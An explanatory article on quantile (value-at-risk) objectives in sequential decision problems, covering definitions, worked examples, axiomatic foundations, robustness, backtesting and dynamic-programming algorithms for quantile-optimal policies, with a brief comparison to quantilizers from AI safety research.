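# Value-at-risk and quantile objectives in sequential decisions

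## Quantiles, value-at-risk and decisions made in steps

An agent with a quantile objective tries to maximize a chosen quantile of its total reward, such as the amount it will reach or exceed with 90% probability. A conventional agent maximizes the average instead. In finance, this quantile is called value-at-risk, or VaR. Regulators have used it since 1996, when an amendment to the Basel accord (the international agreement on how much capital banks must hold) made it the basis for the capital that banks keep against market losses.

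To make a single choice under this criterion, an agent only has to compare probability distributions. It is harder to make choices in steps, where the agent acts, sees what happens and acts again, and for a long time no general theory covered this case. Xia and Pan (2025) trace the history in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*. Filar, Krass and Ross solved a restricted version in 1995 and noted that the general problem was unsolved. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017) were the first to address the general problem, in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*.

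### The decision process and its return

The standard model for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process. Li and colleagues build one for women in the United States who live with HIV and must decide when to begin antiretroviral therapy, which protects the immune system but may raise the risk of heart disease. The state, assessed every six months, consists of the woman's CD4 count (a measure of the strength of the immune system), her age and her time on therapy. Death is also a state, and it is permanent. The two actions are to start therapy for life or to wait another six months. The transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state, depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property. The reward for each period is the number of quality-adjusted life-years she lives in it, meaning time weighted by health.

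A history is the record of states and actions so far: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to the present state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. Many policies use much less than the whole history, and a Markov policy looks only at the present state and the date. Over T steps the agent collects the return

X = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … (T terms),

where r is the reward and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later rewards. With γ = 1 they keep their full weight. Chance enters at every transition, so the return is a random quantity, and each policy gives it a probability distribution. The usual theory ranks policies by the mean of that distribution. But distributions with the same mean can differ greatly in their lower or upper parts, as Li and colleagues point out, and a patient has only one life to draw from hers.

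### Lower and upper quantiles

Suppose that some policy produces four possible returns.

| Return z | Probability | P(X ≤ z) | P(X < z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The third column is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a return of z or less. To find a quantile, we start with a probability α and look up a return. The lower quantile is the smallest z for which P(X ≤ z) is at least α. The upper quantile is the largest z for which P(X < z) is at most α. At α = 0.10, both are 10. At α = 0.20, the lower quantile is still 10, because a return of 10 or less has a probability of exactly 0.20, but the upper quantile is 20, because a return below 20 has that same probability. Every number from 10 to 20 is then a 0.20-quantile.

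Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 to show that a quantile may not be unique. Any number from 0 to 1 is a valid median of the payoff, with 0 the lower median and 1 the upper. The α-quantile is ambiguous in this way only when the distribution function is flat at exactly the height α. This never happens with a bell curve, but it is common when returns take a few values with round probabilities.

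From here on, value-at-risk means the upper quantile of the return:

VaR_α(X) = max { z : P(X < z) ≤ α }.

*Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) describes value-at-risk as the largest lower bound on the return that holds with confidence 1 − α. The level α is the share of worst outcomes that the objective leaves out. Usage varies, so anyone comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses. Li and colleagues work with the lower quantile, as do Xia and Pan.

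Finance usually reverses the sign, so a bank wants a low VaR, while the agent here wants a high one. A risk manager starts from the loss, L = −X, and quotes a confidence level such as 95% or 99%. The 99% VaR is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most 1%. It equals −VaR_0.01(X), where 0.01 is one minus the confidence level. The smallest such bound on the loss corresponds to the largest such bound on the return, so this version of the finance convention leads to the upper quantile, not the lower one. In the table, VaR_0.01 is −40, so the risk manager reports 40. At 95% confidence, VaR_0.05 is 10, so the reported figure is −10, which represents a gain.

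Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes. At α = 0.10 the worst tenth of the table consists of the whole 0.05 chance of −40 and another 0.05 out of the 0.15 chance of 10. The average is therefore (0.05 × −40 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.10 = −15, against a VaR of 10 at the same level. A general formula splits the outcome on the boundary automatically:

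CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − E(max(z − X, 0)) / α }.

At z = 10, the return falls short of z by 50 with probability 0.05, so the average shortfall is 2.5, and 10 − 2.5 / 0.10 is again −15. CVaR takes into account the full size of the −40 return, whereas VaR depends only on that return being below 10. Unlike VaR, CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies a standard set of axioms.

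The sign convention matters here too. Li and colleagues apply to rewards a CVaR formula that averages the outcomes above the quantile. For the outcomes in the table, it gives about 22.2, the mean of the best 90%. Hau and colleagues noted in 2023 that this is a different measure from CVaR and is not coherent. An agent that maximized it would ignore the worst 10% of outcomes, which are the ones CVaR averages.

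### The objective and two of its uses

Given a starting state and a level α fixed in advance, the quantile objective is to find a policy whose return has the highest VaR_α among all policies that may depend on the history. This objective is static, meaning that it applies the quantile once, from the start, to the whole return.

A small example shows why it matters that the policy may depend on the history. The agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability and reaches the same state either way. It then either stops or takes a gamble that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. Suppose α is 0.25. If the agent always stops, it ends with 0 or 10, and the VaR is 0 because the return falls below 10 half of the time. If it always gambles, it ends with −10, 0, 10 or 20, each with probability 0.25, and the VaR is again 0. But if it gambles after a 0 and stops after a 10, it ends with −10 a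 quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, so the VaR is 10. No Markov policy can match this, even a randomized one, because the state is the same after either payment. For an agent that maximizes the mean, some Markov policy is always optimal.

The choice of convention also matters in this example. Under the lower quantile, the policy that gambles only after a 0 scores −10, which is worse than stopping every time. The two conventions agree again when α rises from 0.25 to 0.26.

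Hau and colleagues (2024) consider only deterministic policies that depend on the history, because one of these is always optimal. Dynamic programming can still find it.

A physician, for example, might look for the drug regimen that maximizes the 0.10 quantile of a cautious patient's total improvement in health, which is the improvement the patient has at least a 90% chance of reaching. Li and colleagues computed policies for the 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 quantiles in the HIV model, and the advice differed by quantile. A risk-averse woman of 60 with a CD4 count of 200 should wait, while a less risk-averse woman with the same count should start therapy, accepting the added risk to her heart for the benefit to her immune system.

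Li and colleagues simulated 50,000 courses of the disease for a 20-year-old patient under the ordinary policy, which maximizes the mean, and compared the results with the best attainable value at each quantile. The gap was larger at high quantiles, so a cautious patient had less to gain from the new method than a bold one. The computed advice was also unstable near the points where the best action switches.

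Their other example is a cloud service tuned to the 0.01 quantile to satisfy 99% of its customers. Amazon's standard was stricter. Giuseppe DeCandia and colleagues report that the company measured its internal service agreements at the 99.9th percentile, in a paper on Dynamo, a storage system behind its shop, reproduced in All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007). A typical agreement promised a response within 300 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests, at a peak load of 500 requests a second. If the reward is the negative of the response time, this corresponds to the 0.001 quantile. Amazon's engineers found averages and medians inadequate because customers with long purchase histories can need more processing, and a good average hides their slow pages. They stopped at 99.9% because a higher percentile would have cost much more.

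At that load, one request every two seconds may miss the limit, and the agreement as stated does not bound how late those responses can be. The Dynamo quantile is taken over many separate requests rather than over the return of one long episode, so it illustrates the motive for a quantile objective better than it illustrates the planning problem.

### Quantiles without a quantile objective

Of three other lines of work that use similar words for different aims, distributional reinforcement learning is the most common source of confusion. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from experience. Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of the return, rather than only its mean as older methods did. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, trained a neural network to predict a set of evenly spaced quantiles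 for each action. On a suite of Atari games, their algorithm, QR-DQN, improved the median score by 33% over the previous leading distributional method. The agent still acted to maximize the mean return. As Rojas and Lee (2025) explain in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm averages the predicted quantiles of each action and takes the action with the highest average, which amounts to the highest expected return.

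If the network predicts −40, 20, 30, 40 and 50 for one action and 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 for another, at the quantiles 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the averages are 20 and 14, so QR-DQN takes the first action. An agent that maximized the 0.1 quantile would take the second. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same arrangement in systems with two networks, where one learns the distribution and the other chooses the actions and trains on the distribution's expectation. Sony's GT Sophy, an agent that races cars in the game Gran Turismo, used a quantile method of this family. According to *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods are now a standard approach in the field, so readers can infer little about what an agent maximizes from the word "quantile" in its algorithm's name.

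Percentile criteria for uncertain models change the objective, but they take the quantile over possible models rather than over the random returns within one model. Planners usually estimate transition probabilities and rewards from data, and the estimates may be wrong. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studies criteria for this situation. In the basic version, the planner computes a policy's expected return under each candidate model and chooses the policy that maximizes a low quantile of those expected returns.

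The fair coin shows how the percentile criterion differs from VaR. If the planner knows that the coin is fair, its expected payoff is known to be 0.5, so the percentile criterion gives 0.5 at every level, while the VaR of a single toss at α = 0.10 is 0. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, its expected payoff is either 1 or 0, and the percentile criterion at 0.10 drops to 0. One toss would show which coin it is, but no amount of data would make the tosses of a fair coin predictable.

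The computational problems differ as well. Delage and Mannor found that some forms of their problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the criterion as NP-hard to optimize, meaning that no efficient general solution is known. The word "percentile" does not reliably identify the problem either, since Filar, Krass and Ross used it in 1995 for what is now called VaR, in a model with known probabilities.

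Quantilizers come from research on AI safety. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as a milder alternative to systems that maximize expected utility (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It sorts them by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q. This is attractive because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution (Carey, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, 2019). The expected harm that the utility function leaves out is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

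A quantilizer ranks actions by average utility and uses a quantile as the cut-off in that ranking. An agent with a quantile objective instead ranks policies by a quantile of their return, and has no base distribution to stay close to. If the plan with the highest VaR is one that people would try once in a thousand cases, this agent always adopts it, while a 0.1-quantilizer whose base distribution is human behaviour would pick it at most once in a hundred.

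## What a quantile ranks and what it ignores

An agent with a quantile objective compares two policies by reducing each return distribution to a single number, the chosen quantile. This number cannot fall when all outcomes improve, and using it does not require the returns to be on any particular scale. But it does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. Defenders and critics of quantiles often point to this same property.

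### Better outcomes, added constants and new scales

VaR is monotone, meaning that if a return below z is no more likely under policy A than under policy B for every z, then A's VaR is at least as high as B's. This holds because every z that satisfies P(X < z) ≤ α under B also satisfies it under A. Adding a constant to every outcome also shifts VaR by that constant. Hau and colleagues call any measure with these two properties a "monetary risk measure", a class that also includes the mean and CVaR.

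Although VaR is monotone, two policies can have the same VaR even when one is better at some points of the distribution and worse at none. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, considered this a weakness of the criterion because it leaves the agent indifferent between too many options.

VaR's third property, which the mean lacks, is that it ranks policies the same way after every return x is replaced with φ(x), where φ is any continuous and strictly increasing function. The event φ(X) < φ(z) is the same as the event X < z, so the VaR of the transformed return is φ applied to the original VaR. For example, an even chance of 0 or 25 has a mean of 12.5, which beats a sure return of 9, but if we take square roots, the means become 2.5 and 3, and the sure return wins. At α = 0.10, the VaRs are 0 and 9 before taking square roots and 0 and 3 after, so the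 sure return wins both times.

A quantile objective needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. In a decision process, this ranking must be of whole returns rather than individual rewards. Rewards of 9 and 0 have a larger sum than rewards of 4 and 4, but their square roots have a smaller sum. A nonlinear rescaling of the reward at each step can therefore change which policy has the highest VaR.

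### Two loans and the coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and used the word "coherent" for measures that have them all. For a measure ρ of returns, where higher is better, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as large as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c.
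- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ > 0.
- Superadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

People in finance usually state the last property for losses, with the inequality reversed, and call it subadditivity. The idea is that combining two positions should not create risk that neither had. VaR satisfies the first three properties. Homogeneity follows from the rescaling rule, since multiplying by a positive number is an increasing function.

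The fourth property fails for two independent loans that each return 0 with probability 0.96 and −100 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05, each loan has a VaR of 0, because the probability of a return below 0 is only 0.04. A lender who holds both loses nothing with probability 0.96² = 0.9216, loses 100 with probability 0.0768 and loses 200 with probability 0.0016. The probability of losing at least 100 is 0.0784, which is more than 0.05, so the VaR of the pair is −100, while the two separate VaRs add up to 0.

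If the lender doubles the first loan instead of adding the second, it loses 200 with probability 0.04, and the VaR is still 0. By this criterion, it is better to lend everything to one borrower than to split the money between two independent ones. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, defends quantiles on other grounds but accepts that they do not capture a preference for diversification, and advises against using them where the spread of outcomes matters.

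Whether superadditivity holds depends on the distributions. If two returns are jointly normal and α is below one half, the VaR of each return, and of their sum, is its mean minus the same multiple of its standard deviation. Superadditivity then holds because the standard deviation of the sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. The loans violate it because each loan's chance of default is within the 5% allowance, but the chance that at least one defaults exceeds it.

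### Holding half of each, or tossing a coin

The common description of VaR as non-convex is accurate when an agent adds random payoffs together, but it can mislead when the agent randomizes between policies.

VaR is neither concave nor convex in payoffs. If it were concave, a half-and-half blend of two payoffs would always score at least the average of their VaRs. If it were convex, the blend would score at most the average. Half of each loan gives a loss of 50 with probability 0.0768 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.0016. The VaR is −50, below the average of 0, which rules out concavity. If the default probability of each loan rises to 0.06, each loan alone has a VaR of −100. The blend loses at least 50 with probability 0.1164 but loses the full 100 with probability only 0.0036, so its VaR is −50. This is above the average, which rules out convexity. A search that moves from one portfolio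 to a slightly better one can get stuck at a local peak.

Suppose instead that the lender tosses a coin to choose one whole loan to hold. With the original default probability, the lender loses 100 with probability 0.04 whichever way the coin lands, so the VaR is 0 rather than −50. The coin toss averages the two loans' probability distributions instead of averaging their payoffs, as the blend does.

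The VaR of a mixture of two distributions lies between their individual VaRs. Call these a and b, with a ≤ b. The probability of a return below a is at most α under both distributions, and therefore under the mixture, so the mixture's VaR is at least a. For any z above b, the probability of a return below z is greater than α under both distributions, and therefore under the mixture, so the mixture's VaR is at most b. In the terminology of *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (Bellini and Peri, 2021), quantiles are both quasi-concave and quasi-convex with respect to mixtures.

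An agent that tosses a coin between two policies at the start therefore can never do better than the better of the two, so randomizing does not help. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, show that, over a fixed number of steps, a deterministic policy can be optimal using only the present state and the reward accumulated so far, as in the earlier policy of gambling only after a 0.

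The VaR of a mixture of two policies lies between their individual VaRs, but it is not their weighted average. If a policy that always returns 0 is mixed with one that always returns 10, the VaR at α = 0.10 is 10 when the first policy has a probability of at most 0.10, and 0 when that probability is higher. An agent can compute a mean in stages by averaging the means of each branch. Manski notes that quantiles do not combine in this way, which causes much of the difficulty of using them in sequential decisions.

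### A loss of any size

Suppose a policy returns 20 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. At α = 0.10 its VaR is 20. If we replace the −10 with −1,000,000, the VaR is still 20, although the mean falls from 18.5 to −49,981. An agent whose objective is VaR is indifferent between the two policies, but this indifference alone gives it no reason to bring about the larger loss.

The probability of the loss does affect the VaR. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.11, the VaR falls from 20 to the value of the loss. The size of gains above the quantile, like the size of losses below it, has no effect. If the policy returned 1,000 instead of 20 half of the time, its VaR would still be 20.

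Bellini and Peri formalize this property as locality. A measure is local if its value depends only on the distribution function in an arbitrarily small interval around that value. Rearranging the probability outside the interval does not change the value, provided that none of it crosses from one side to the other.

They also prove something close to the converse. Any measure that is local and monotone, gives a sure return its own value and meets a mild continuity condition must be a quantile, or a generalized quantile whose level changes with the amount at stake. In their example, a risk manager reports the 95% VaR of the loss if that VaR is at least a reference amount of capital, and otherwise reports the smaller of the reference amount and the 99% VaR. This rule depends on more than a single quantile, but it is still local, so making the losses beyond the reported figure larger does not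 change it.

Manski proposes that the agent rank policies by one quantile, break ties with a second, break any remaining ties with a third, and so on. With enough quantiles, a policy that is better than another at some quantiles and worse at none always ranks higher. If the second quantile in the example is at 0.01, the agent prefers the policy that can lose 10 to the one that can lose 1,000,000. But the second quantile matters only when the policies tie exactly on the first. If the dangerous policy's usual return rises from 20 to 20.01, the agent chooses it again.

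### What the axioms establish

Despite this defect, quantile maximization has a theoretical basis as exact as that of many rival criteria. Manski asked whether sensible models of choice could rely on ordinal utility alone, so that their predictions stay the same under every increasing rescaling of utility. Expected utility fails this test, as the square roots above illustrate, but maximizing a quantile of utility passes it, as does maximizing the probability that utility exceeds a fixed value. Manski offered these two criteria as possible forms of rational behaviour alongside expected utility, and left the axioms to others.

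Manski showed that the level α can represent the agent's whole attitude to risk. Here, one policy is riskier than another if it gives more probability to both low and high returns, so that the two distribution functions cross once. When two agents with quantile objectives choose between such policies, the agent with the higher α is more inclined to take the riskier one. The policies need not have equal means, whereas the usual comparison under expected utility requires them to.

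*An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* (Chambers, 2009) shows that a measure must be a quantile if it follows every continuous and strictly increasing rescaling, is monotone and satisfies a continuity condition. Bellini and Peri describe the first step of the proof, which concerns a return with only two possible values, x and y. Some increasing rescaling leaves x and y in place and moves every other number. Because this rescaling does not change the distribution, it cannot change the measure's value, so that value must be x or y. As the probability of the worse outcome rises, the measure has to switch from the better outcome to the worse one at some threshold, which is α.

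Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022, *One axiom to rule them all*) characterize quantiles with the rescaling axiom alone, in a slightly stronger version that also allows functions with flat stretches. Monotonicity and continuity follow from it. They also show that no measure commutes with every increasing function once functions with jumps are allowed. The choice between the lower and the upper quantile depends on which functions with jumps the measure commutes with.

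Rostek starts from an agent's choices among actions whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, without assuming any probabilities. Five axioms on these choices imply that the agent acts as if it assigned probabilities to the states and maximized a quantile of the outcome. These probabilities are unique if the quantile's level is strictly between 0 and 1. At level 0 the agent maximizes its worst possible outcome, and at level 1 its best, so only the set of possible outcomes matters at these levels.

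The central axiom concerns what Rostek calls a pivotal event. Suppose a farmer assigns probability 0.05 to a drought, 0.60 to a normal year and 0.35 to a good year. At α = 0.10, the normal year is pivotal. The farmer's choice among crops may depend on the normal harvest, but changing the drought harvest makes no difference as long as it stays below the normal one.

The axioms already contain the insensitivity to size, so they give no independent argument for accepting it. Rostek's pivotal event is almost a direct statement of it. The rescaling axiom also implies it, since some increasing function maps −10 to −1,000,000 and leaves 20 unchanged. Accepting that no increasing function should change the ranking of policies means accepting that the larger loss is no worse for the purpose of choice. That may be reasonable for school grades, but the theorems give no reason to accept it for money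 or years of life, where the distance between outcomes has meaning.

*Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2021) summarizes a related result by Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao, who proved that an agent's preferences take the quantile form if and only if its tastes and beliefs are completely separable. An agent that maximizes expected utility can accept a more likely loss if the loss is small enough, or refuse a very unlikely one because it is huge. An agent with a quantile objective does not trade off the size of a loss against its probability.

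### When outcomes have only an order

Separating tastes from probabilities helps when nobody can say how much better one outcome is than another. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people often give a learning agent feedback in words such as "excellent", "good" and "bad". To maximize a mean, someone has to turn these words into numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine the result.

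Suppose one policy always earns "good", while another earns "excellent" with probability 0.8 and "bad" with probability 0.2. If "excellent", "good" and "bad" are worth 2, 1 and 0, the means are 1 for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. If they are worth 10, 9 and 0, the means are 9 and 8. At α = 0.10, the quantile is "good" for the first policy and "bad" for the second, whatever the numbers, as long as they preserve the order. Gilbert and colleagues require only a ranking of whole episodes, so an expert does not have to specify a numerical reward function. Rostek adds that a planner can use a quantile for a population whose members value outcomes differently, provided that they all prefer more to less.

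This is the best reason to use a quantile objective, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem. In many decision processes, rewards add up over time, so the designers have already decided how much each outcome is worth, and a quantile objective discards part of that information. It also discards some of the order of the outcomes. If a fourth word, "catastrophic", is added below "bad", and a policy earns it with probability 0.05, the objective at α = 0.10 has the same value whether that outcome is catastrophic or merely bad, although the person giving the feedback has ranked the two.

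A designer who has only ordinal data can instead use Manski's other model, which needs only an order and a cut-off. If the agent maximizes the probability of ending above "catastrophic", even a 5% chance of catastrophe counts against a policy. But this objective treats all outcomes above the cut-off as equally good.

### Robustness before and after optimization

Statisticians value quantiles because extreme observations hardly affect them. Suppose a file of 1,000 recorded returns contains a typing error, −1,000,000 in place of −10. The error lowers the mean by about 1,000, but if −10 lay below the 0.10 quantile, that quantile does not change. Quantiles also exist for distributions with tails too heavy for a mean to exist, which Rostek mentions in insurance, finance and studies of income. The statistician Roger Koenker, whom Bellini and Peri quote, attributes the robustness of quantiles to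 their locality.

However, locality also made the agent above indifferent between losing 10 and losing 1,000,000. The calculation is the same whether the extreme figure is a typing error or a real event. This robustness helps an analyst who suspects that the extremes in the data are errors, but it is the wrong property for an agent whose most extreme losses are real and are the ones its designers fear most.

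The robustness also disappears when someone optimizes the quantile instead of just measuring it. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) finds that VaR is not robust in any of the three kinds of optimization problem it treats, two of them under extra assumptions. The optimal plan's outcomes always jump at the quantile being optimized, so a small error in the model can have a large effect.

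If a plan returns 20 with probability 0.90 and −1,000,000 with probability 0.10, its VaR at α = 0.10 is 20. If the true probability of the loss is 0.101, the VaR is −1,000,000, though the mean changes by only about 1%. A quantile can therefore be extremely sensitive to errors in the probability of tail losses, even though it is insensitive to errors in their size. Optimization pushes plans towards the point where this sensitivity to probability is greatest.

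### Scoring forecasts of a quantile

Quantiles are also convenient to estimate and check. Suppose that a forecaster names a number t and then observes the return X. The forecaster pays a penalty of 1 − α for each unit by which t was too high, or α for each unit by which it was too low. The expected penalty is

E[ (1 − α) max(t − X, 0) + α max(X − t, 0) ],

and an α-quantile minimizes it. Raising t slightly adds (1 − α) times the probability that X is below t and saves α times the probability that X is above it. For a continuous distribution, the two balance where P(X < t) = α.

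A measure that minimizes an expected penalty of this kind is called elicitable. The mean is also elicitable, with squared error as its penalty. When a measure is elicitable, a supervisor can compare two forecasters of it by their average penalties on past data. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) stresses the importance of elicitability for backtesting, which means checking risk forecasts against later outcomes.

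The four-outcome distribution used earlier to define quantiles has returns of −40, 10, 20 and 30. At α = 0.10, the expected penalty is 5.85 for a forecast of −40, 3.35 for 10 and 4.35 for 20, so 10 is best. Replacing the −40 outcome with −1,000,000 raises all three penalties by the same amount, about 45,000, so the size of the loss cancels out of the comparison and 10 still beats the other two forecasts.

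An even simpler backtest counts how often the return fell below the stated VaR. A bank that reports a 99% VaR each day should have losses beyond it on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. The count is easy to apply because it needs no model of the tail, but two banks with three exceedances each get the same result even if one lost slightly more than its reported VaR and the other lost everything. Fadina and colleagues note that VaR is still widely used for backtesting and capital calculations, although recent Basel accords proposed replacing it with expected shortfall.

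Kou and Peng use elicitability to argue against that replacement. They show that only two kinds of measure, the mean and the median shortfall (the median of the losses in the tail), are elicitable and also satisfy a set of economic axioms for choice under risk. For bank capital rules, they recommend the median shortfall over CVaR, which averages the tail losses. For a continuous distribution, though, the median of the worst 10% of returns is the 0.05 quantile. The median shortfall is therefore a VaR at a stricter level, and in this case it stays the same however large the losses in the worst 5% become.

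## Two exact ways to compute a quantile-optimal policy

An agent that maximizes its mean return can plan backwards. It finds the best action and the best attainable mean for every state on the last date, uses these to do the same for the date before, and continues until it reaches the start. Each step uses the Bellman recursion,

V_t(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′) ],

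where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If we simply replace the mean with a quantile, this recursion gives wrong answers. Planning backwards works again if the agent keeps track of one extra number, which can be either the reward it still has to earn or the probability of failure it can still afford.

### Why the ordinary recursion fails

Suppose chance first sends the agent to state G or state B. In either state, the agent plays safe or gambles, and then the episode ends.

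| State | Probability | Safe return | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.95 | 10 | 12 with probability 0.95, −100 with probability 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 20 with probability 0.2, −1000 with probability 0.8 |

Let α be 0.09. An agent that copies the ordinary recursion finds the best VaR at this level in each state separately. In G it gambles, because the return falls below 12 with probability only 0.05, and 12 is better than 10. In B it plays safe, because 0 is better than −1000. From the start, the agent gets a value of 12 with probability 0.95 and 0 with probability 0.05, so it calculates a VaR of 12.

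The true VaR of this policy is 0. The return falls below 12 whenever the agent reaches B (probability 0.05) or loses the gamble in G (probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). These probabilities add up to 0.0975, which is more than 0.09. The recursion used the allowance of 0.09 twice, first at the start to ignore B and then inside G to ignore the loss of 100. There are only four deterministic policies to compare.

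| Action in G | Action in B | P(X < 10) | P(X < 12) | VaR at 0.09 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0 | 6.08 |
| Safe | Gamble | 0.04 | 0.99 | 10 | −30.3 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0.0875 | 0.0875 | 12 | −33.72 |

The best policy gambles in both states, and the policy from the faulty recursion has the lowest VaR of the four. The agent cannot judge the gamble in G without knowing what it would do in B, because gambles in the two states use up the same 0.09.

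Applying a quantile afresh at every step is a recognized method, but it optimizes a nested objective instead of the static one. Li and colleagues tested it on a small problem in which a player moves along a row of positions with different rewards. In three random instances, the nested policies never beat the best attainable quantile of the total return, although some came close at particular quantile levels.

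Rewards collected along the way cause a further problem. The objective depends on whether the total reward ends above a certain threshold, but the current state does not show how much more the agent needs to exceed it. This is why the agent in the earlier example should gamble only after receiving a 0.

### Tracking the remaining target

The definition of VaR leads directly to a solution. Because the shortfall probability P(X < z), the chance of ending below a target z, never falls as z rises,

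VaR_α(X) ≥ z if and only if P(X < z) ≤ α.

The agent can check whether any policy has a VaR of at least z by finding the policy with the lowest shortfall probability at z, F*(z), and comparing that probability with α. The best VaR is the largest z for which F*(z) ≤ α. Gilbert and colleagues proved this for both the upper and the lower quantile.

This helps because a probability is a mean. If we charge the agent 1 when it falls short of the target and 0 when it does not, its expected charge is the shortfall probability, and the ordinary recursion can minimize that. The agent only has to add the remaining target, which is z minus the reward collected so far, to the state. The recursion is

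F_t(s, z) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F_{t+1}(s′, z − r(s, a, s′)),

and at the end F_T(s, z) is 1 if z is above 0 and 0 otherwise. If the agent discounts later rewards, it also divides the remaining target by γ after each step.

For each target in the example, the agent finds the lowest shortfall probability in G and in B, then weights the two by 0.95 and 0.05.

| Target z | Lowest shortfall in G | Lowest shortfall in B | F*(z) at the start |
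|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 (safe) | 0 (safe) | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 10 | 0 (safe) | 0.8 (gamble) | 0.04 |
| Above 10, up to 12 | 0.05 (gamble) | 0.8 (gamble) | 0.0875 |
| Above 12, up to 20 | 1 (either) | 0.8 (gamble) | 0.99 |
| Above 20 | 1 (either) | 1 (either) | 1 |

The largest target with a shortfall probability of at most 0.09 is 12, and the agent gambles in both states to reach it. For any target above 0, it gambles in B because the safe payment of 0 always misses the target, while the gamble succeeds one time in five.

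In a larger problem, the agent has to search for the right z. Xia and Pan point out that the number of possible reward totals to try can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Gilbert and colleagues use a binary search instead. They test a target in the middle of the range, keep the upper half if the shortfall probability is within α and the lower half if it is not, and repeat. For a million possible totals, this takes about 20 tests, each requiring one backward pass through the problem.

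Xia and Pan search in a different way, by policy iteration, which improves a complete policy in rounds. Adapted from the lower quantile to the upper, their procedure is:

1. Start with any policy and compute its VaR, λ.
2. Find the policy that minimizes P(X ≤ λ), using the recursion with the remaining target.
3. If the minimum is at most α, the new policy has a VaR above λ. Adopt it and return to step 1 to compute its VaR.
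4. If the minimum is greater than α, no policy has a VaR above λ, so the current policy is optimal.

Under the lower quantile, the minimum in step 3 must be strictly below α. The procedure always ends because every round raises the VaR and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. It can also skip many targets, since each new λ is the VaR of the improved policy, which may be far above the old λ.

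Suppose the agent in the example starts by playing safe in both states, so λ is 10. Gambling in both states minimizes the probability of a return of 10 or less, at 0.0875. This is below 0.09, so the agent adopts that policy, and λ rises to 12. The lowest attainable probability of a return of 12 or less is 0.99, so the search ends after two rounds.

The agent must keep the policy it had before the final test and discard the one that the test produces. No action in G can yield more than 12, so all the actions there tie in the final minimization, and if it selects the safe one, the VaR drops back to 10. Xia and Pan warn that a policy that minimizes the probability of ending at or below the optimal VaR is usually not optimal itself, and that the agent should instead aim to exceed the next lower possible total.

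### Dividing a probability budget

Li and colleagues instead keep α fixed and treat it as a budget, the total probability with which the return may fall below the value the agent is trying to secure. The agent divides this budget among the states it might reach next.

Suppose an action leads to states s₁ to s_n with probabilities p₁ to p_n. The shortfall probability at z is then the weighted sum of the shortfall probabilities in those states,

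P(X < z) = Σ p_i · P(X < z | s_i).

The agent gives each next state its own level q_i, which is the largest shortfall probability it will accept if it arrives there. The plan stays within the budget if Σ p_i q_i is at most α. For a given set of levels, the best return that all the next states can secure is the lowest of their VaRs, so the agent chooses the levels that make this lowest VaR as high as possible. The recursion is

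v_t(s, α) = max over a, max over q of min over i of [ r(s, a, s_i) + v_{t+1}(s_i, q_i) ], subject to Σ p_i q_i ≤ α,

where the minimum leaves out any state whose level is 1. Such a state is a written-off branch, meaning that all its outcomes may fall below the quantile without lowering it. Hau and colleagues express this by setting the value at level 1 to infinity, and their optimal policy may take any action there.

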